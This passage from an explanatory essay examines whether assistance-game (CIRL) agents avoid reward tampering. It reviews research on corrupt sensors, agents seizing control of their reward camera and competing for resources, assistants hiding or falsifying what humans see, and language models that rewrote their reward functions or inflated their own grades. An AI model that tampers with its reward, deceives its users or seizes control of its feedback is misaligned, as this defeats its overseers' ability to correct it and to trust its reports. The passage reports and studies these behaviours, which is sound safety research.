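Both explanations predict that Robbie will see Harriet trying to stay and that they will end up in state 1 half the time, so watching her in state 2 can't change the odds between the two explanations. Watching her in state 1 doesn't help either, because her actions there have no effect on where they go next, and so Robbie can't learn from them which state she prefers. If he considers working sensors more likely than corrupt ones, he concludes that she prefers state 2. He then stays there for good and gets none of the reward he could have had.

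The example requires every observation bearing on Harriet's preference to come from the corrupt state. Some other details can change. Robbie can enter state 2 at will while Harriet cannot, but the example would also work if he got there by chance, as long as he could stay. The error also doesn't have to be in his sensors. A programmer might have put a simple automatic controller in Harriet's place in state 2, and Robbie might mistake its choices for hers.

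Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and suggest that a highly intelligent CIRL agent may be prone to it, because such an agent may find states where all the evidence points to a very high reward. Robbie hasn't taken control of anything, though, and he would leave at once if he learned that his sensors were corrupt. The example is therefore consistent with Russell's claim that a CIRL agent has no incentive to mask the signal, but it shows that lacking that incentive doesn't keep the agent out of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues also note that the example has to be much more contrived than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

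### Checking a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. A robot in the shower therefore learns the shower's reward only through a sensor that the shower has damaged. *Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction by letting an agent in state s receive a report R̂_s(s′) about the reward of a state s′ that may differ from s. In the kitchen, where its sensors work, the robot can ask a person whether it should stand in the shower.

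Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts its observations. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt or (1, 1) if state 1 is. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes rewards for both states from each state. If it observes (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

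Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, provided that it can get information about each state's reward from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q different states. In the second case, it accepts the value given by the majority, which is correct because at most q of the states are corrupt. Under these conditions, the average regret per step of the Bayesian agent that failed in Theorem 16 falls to zero.

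Ordinary reinforcement learning does worst on this test because it allows no cross-checking. CIRL is a borderline case. Harriet's actions tell Robbie about states she could soon reach from the present one, so he has more than one viewpoint but often fewer than he needs. Learning values from stories does better, because stories can describe any state and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. So does a form of semi-supervised learning in which a person carefully evaluates selected situations, perhaps while the agent is back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources.

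The guarantee holds only if the errors depend on the agent's state, as sensor faults do. If the people who tell the stories or make the evaluations share a mistake, the agent will receive it from every state and the majority will be wrong. The model also assumes that the corruption function is fixed, so it does not cover an agent whose actions change how its observations are corrupted, for example by building a box around itself that feeds it false observations.

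### What if the human wanted the reward to be sent?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, raise a problem that remains even when every sensor works. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the sending of the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

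Cohen, who was about to join Russell's research centre at Berkeley, explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which it is the number the camera records. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

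An agent that considers both models plausible has a reason to test them. If it holds a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera, it receives that number, which refutes the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that such an agent could always use more energy to protect the camera, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

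The argument requires six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its rewards come from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out considering the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one.
4. Testing the models is cheap.
5. There is some course of action by which the agent could secure control of its reward.
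6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest over that control if winning is possible.

Cohen thinks the third assumption would fail for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes a planet and a computer simulating chess. But an agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Designers can't easily train that model away. If they cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid, the agent can hypothesise that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

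The value of information usually supports Russell's argument, but here it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the signal. However, covering the camera with paper is a useful test only for an agent that treats whatever number it receives as its reward. In an assistance game, Robbie never observes his payoff. If he covers the camera himself and has a good likelihood model, he can infer that the number he receives is unrelated to Harriet's preferences and can't rule out any hypothesis about them.

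In the interview, Cohen says the same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent sees a record of human actions and tries to infer their purpose. The person may have acted to bring about good things for themselves. But the actions also entered human-like actions into the agent's machine, and that could have been their purpose. An agent that believed this second explanation would take over the machine to keep such entries coming. Cohen considers this "generally the same problem", but concedes that an agent might find the second explanation less plausible here than its counterpart in the case of rewards.

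The earlier keypad example shows how much depends on that plausibility. Jamming the keypad lowers Robbie's chance of making the right product by 0.3. Let p be the probability he gives to the hypothesis that all she wants is for the keypad to transmit a 1. An honest keypad does so with probability 0.58 and a jammed one always does. Jamming before he has seen her score pays only if

0.42p > 0.3(1 − p)

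which requires p to be above about 0.42. But Robbie could also take the honest score, make the batch and jam the keypad afterwards. If he needs no more information and jamming has no other cost, any p above zero is then enough. Russell's argument gives Robbie a reason to leave the keypad alone only while he still has something to learn from it.

The interviewers raise with Cohen the researcher Alex Turner's objection that trained agents do not aim at reward. Training selects agents by their reward, but those agents need not care about reward or even know of it. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it works. For example, an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as information about what counts as success, and it can interfere with that observation. This answers the objection for agents that keep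 learning their goals after training, but not for those that leave training with a fixed goal.

### Where the likelihood model comes from

Robbie would benefit from learning by experience when to trust his meter, but he would have to compare its readings with what Harriet wants, which he never observes directly. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues make this point about direct learning agents, which cannot learn the likelihood model from data within the model.

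Researchers usually model the human in an assistance game as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she takes an action more often the better it serves her goal. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, since a forged action need not serve anyone's goal. If Robbie forged Harriet's actions and interpreted them with this model, he would treat the forgeries as evidence of what she wants.

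Even when the human's action is genuine, a likelihood model has to cover what the human would have done under other preferences. The robot's update therefore depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it sees, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games. In the paperclip game, Robbie could interpret Harriet's choice to make one paperclip and one staple only because he knew what she would have made if she had valued paperclips differently.

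The designer of a direct learning agent has to supply a likelihood model, including how probable each signal is when something has corrupted it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose designer doesn't have to specify this. It pursues the reward function its user *would have* given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It can learn how corrections work from experience, provided that they work the same way under the safe policy as under its own, but its designer must still choose a policy that really is safe.

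## Does the argument carry over to real people and to trained systems?

So far we have assumed that Harriet sees the whole state of the world, that her preferences stay the same, and that Robbie has exactly the objective his designer chose. Real people and trained machines may not meet any of these conditions.

### What Robbie might hide from Harriet

In a *partially observable* assistance game, each player sees only part of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, examines whether an assistant in such a game would ever keep information from the human, whose goal it shares, as in any assistance game. This wouldn't be wireheading, because the assistant would be interfering with her observations, not with its own reward signal. It would still matter for Russell's argument, because the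 assistant learns from the human's choices, which depend on what she sees.

*Observation interference* is an action by the assistant that leaves the human less informed than another action would, even though both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff. One observation is less informative than another if the human could produce the first from the second without knowing the state, but could not produce the second from the first.

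Sometimes the best assistant reveals its own failures. Suppose Robbie installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. Harriet can then run an experiment or do nothing. The experiment is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing. If Robbie turns logging on first, she runs it only after a successful installation, and her expected payoff rises to 0.5. By contrast, earlier work cited by Emmons and colleagues found an incentive to hide error messages in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to give answers that human raters prefer.

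Robbie had no private information in that example, and an assistant without any provably never needs to interfere if the human plays optimally. But suppose Harriet asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and Robbie can see which ones are compatible with her other software, but she can't. He can't send her a message, but he can remove versions from the list, and his best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If only one of four available versions is compatible, filtering the list raises her chance of choosing it from 25%, if she chooses at random, to 100%.

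This seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts a single agent. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at Robbie's whole policy. Removing a version destroys information when considered alone. But if Harriet knows that Robbie removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shorter list that she couldn't learn from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when Robbie's whole policy is considered. If Robbie's policy did withhold information, he could switch to a more informative one, and Harriet could ignore the extra detail and act as before, so the extra information cannot lower the best payoff the two can reach together.

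Robbie no longer has an incentive to edit the list if he can tell Harriet what he knows. The proof assumes that he gives up nothing by sending messages and that she understands them, and Emmons and colleagues doubt that either will always hold in practice.

Robbie may also interfere with what Harriet sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose Harriet must choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors, and she mildly prefers one brand of processor. Later Robbie will choose a computer for her and will need to know whether she prefers ordinary or graphics processors. Her choice is worth at most 1, and his is worth 10 if he gets it right and 0 if he doesn't. If he shows her the true options, she picks her favourite brand and he learns nothing useful. If he thinks the two preferences are equally likely, the expected total is then 1 + 5 = 6. If he instead makes one of the computers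 look like a graphics machine, he learns what he needs from her choice, and the total is at least 10.

Harriet could make the trick unnecessary by using her first choice as a code, picking the left-hand computer to mean "graphics", but people are unlikely to have agreed on such a convention. A more natural way to remove Robbie's incentive is to let the two tell each other what they know. If they can't, Russell's argument gives Robbie a reason to mislead Harriet, because he values informative evidence about her preferences and here he gets the most informative evidence by showing her something false.

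The remaining incentive comes from human error. Harriet must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. Robbie can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so when she believes the better setting is worth v more than the other, she picks it with probability

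e^v / (e^v + 1)

With the manual, she picks correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and her average payoff is 3.86. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, so she picks correctly 98.2% of the time and averages 3.93. Robbie therefore does slightly better by showing her the summary, even though neither player has private information.

The result depends on how error-prone she is. At β = 0.1 she makes many more mistakes, and the same formula gives a higher result with the manual, 2.60 to 2.39. If she never made mistakes, she would average 4 with either. Emmons and colleagues used only this model of human error and did no tests with people.

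Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding options can both help and hurt. Harriet chooses one of five products. Each is worth the sum of two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees one rating for every product, while Robbie sees the other rating for some of them and can hide products from her. They ran 30,000 trials, varying how many products he hid, how many ratings he saw and how reliably she chose. When he saw two ratings and she chose almost at random, he did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew about them.

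If Harriet always picks the best product she can see, the average payoffs follow directly from the rules:

| Products hidden | Robbie sees no ratings | Robbie sees all five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

This doesn't refute Russell, since Robbie interferes only when doing so raises Harriet's true reward. But it makes his behaviour harder to judge from outside, because an assistant that hides options to help its user may look just like one that hides them for some other reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

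### Preferences that change

Russell's conclusion that a robot has no incentive to change people's preferences depends on his stipulation that it serves their *original* ones. Under that stipulation, if Harriet wants product A, Robbie gains nothing by persuading her to want B instead.

Suppose Harriet tries B at a friend's house and comes to prefer it. A robot that serves her original preferences keeps making A, which she no longer wants. The stipulation protects her from manipulation by making the robot ignore every change of mind, including those she would endorse. A designer could try to include her original wishes about how her tastes should develop, but would then have to specify which influences she would accept.

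Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, let the human's preferences change between rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). They fix the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can follow her changing tastes but cannot steer them. This makes the sales talk impossible instead of giving Robbie a reason to avoid it. They also prove that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance if an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. This worst-case result doesn't rule out good assistance for people whose tastes respond to a machine in milder ways.

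### What training does with a reward

The argument also assumes that a designer can give a machine a chosen objective. Alex Turner's objection, often stated as "reward is not the optimization target", challenges this for machines that learn by training. Consider REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. After a network takes action a in state s and receives reward r, the method changes the network's parameters φ by

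Δφ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to that action, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. The baseline b is usually an average of recent rewards, and η sets the size of the step. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Turner therefore compares a reward to a learning rate for a single piece of data. The formula does not require the finished network to represent the reward or to want more of it.

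In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent, Q-learning and policy search, have no representation of their objective at all, so they can't assess whether it is the wrong one. He still holds that the reward signal defines the objective they optimise. Turner agrees about the mechanism but denies that reward defines the objective, because a network might learn habits or goals that merely correlated with reward during training.

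If Turner is right, Russell's prediction of wireheading becomes less certain. AlphaGo++ gets its reward reprogrammed because it foresees a higher total reward. A trained network would reason this way only if training had given it reward as a goal. It could also tamper with its reward without having that goal, if it happened to do so during training and the resulting rewards reinforced the action.

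The objection also makes Russell's remedy less certain. If a designer writes down an assistance game and trains a network on its payoffs, those payoffs enter the formula as any other reward would, and the network might learn to make whatever product people usually wanted in training. Even if a robot with Russell's objective would provably leave the keypad alone, training may not produce such a robot.

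### Tampering by language models

Experiments on language models can at least show whether training on a signal leads to tampering. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new setting, some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of trials. Further training against gaming and training to be harmless did not eliminate the behavior.

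Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed that experiment and 18 other studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, measured all of it, and would generalise to real use. They rated Denison and colleagues' experiment "proceed with caution" on all three counts. A second study, of reasoning models that gamed their tasks, also pointed towards reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. Uuk and colleagues called the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and direction rather than how likely the behaviour is. Their main doubt is whether models would do the same without the artificial training or particular prompts. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence of how often the models of late 2026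 tamper with their rewards.

Denison and colleagues' result is still relevant to Turner's objection because the models went from gaming to a kind of tampering that training had never rewarded. They may have acquired reward as a goal, or a general habit of exploiting loopholes. The low rate of tampering fits either explanation.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran a more controlled experiment in which a model could set its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: simple arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE. There were three conditions:

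- **Control:** The model answered, and an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- **Honest:** The model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** The model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from giving the model control of the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On film reviews, where right answers are clearer, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

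Part of the 0.55 gap may come from comparing two different scales. The external measure, ROUGE, scores how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because removing the grade's control over the reward greatly reduced the inflation. Models did not always give up the task when they inflated their grades. Mistral, for example, inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic.

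The experimenters gave the models control of the reward signal, so the models didn't have to find a way to seize it. They also didn't need to want reward, because REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whenever the grade is the reward. The experiment supports Russell's diagnosis of what goes wrong when a learner controls its own training signal. It doesn't test his remedy, because neither model treated its grade as evidence about what someone else wanted. Denison and colleagues' models didn't implement that remedy either.

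### Building assistance-game agents

Researchers have begun to build larger systems that are closer to that design. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the human knows the house plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals. The human and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block, and −1 for each wrong one.

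A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the design makes many mistakes that reduce the reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building so it can place the blocks itself.

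AssistanceZero instead separates learning the goal from acting on it. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible plans. AssistanceZero therefore explicitly represents its uncertainty about the goal, which Russell said common reinforcement learners don't do.

In tests with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

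Turner's objection still applies to part of this system. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the assistant did just as well when they switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. The assistant was then following a trained policy and no longer explicitly used its predictions about the goal to plan. The experiments also didn't test tampering, because the simulator supplied the true reward during training and the Minecraft world contained no scoring device for the assistant to alter.

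Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method might extend to language models. One model would play a person with a task, the assistant would talk with it, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. They argue that fooling the simulated person would earn no reward, so the assistant would have less incentive to deceive. But the judge's score would be the training reward, so an assistant that learned to fool the judge would still be rewarded.

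The algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 guarantee that, over many rounds, the human and assistant together approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. The guarantees do not cover tampering, which cannot arise in this version of the game because the assistant sees the true reward after every round and cannot falsify it.

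A second algorithm from the same month addresses the risk that a robot misreads a person's actions. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human, Harriet, and then a robot, Robbie, each add one block to a small tower. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Harriet wants the first shape, but Robbie gives it a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. If Robbie assumes that she chose as though she were building alone, he reasons that she would always place it there for the first shape and half the time for the second. His confidence in the first shape rises only to 1/3, so he puts his block on top and spoils it. Harriet would also have spoiled it by placing her own block on top.

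The algorithm has Robbie assume that Harriet chose her move with his response in mind. If Harriet had wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, so Robbie can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first. This inference works in one step only when Harriet loses nothing by signalling this way, and it relies on people choosing their actions partly to inform the robot. "Corrigible" here means that Harriet can always convey her goal, not that Robbie would let her switch him off. Robbie has no reward signal to tamper with, since he can only place blocks and watch Harriet place hers.

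None of these three projects tested Russell's claim directly. A direct test would put a scoring device inside the game, where the assistant could reach it, and compare two assistants that differed only in whether they pursued the score or used it as evidence.
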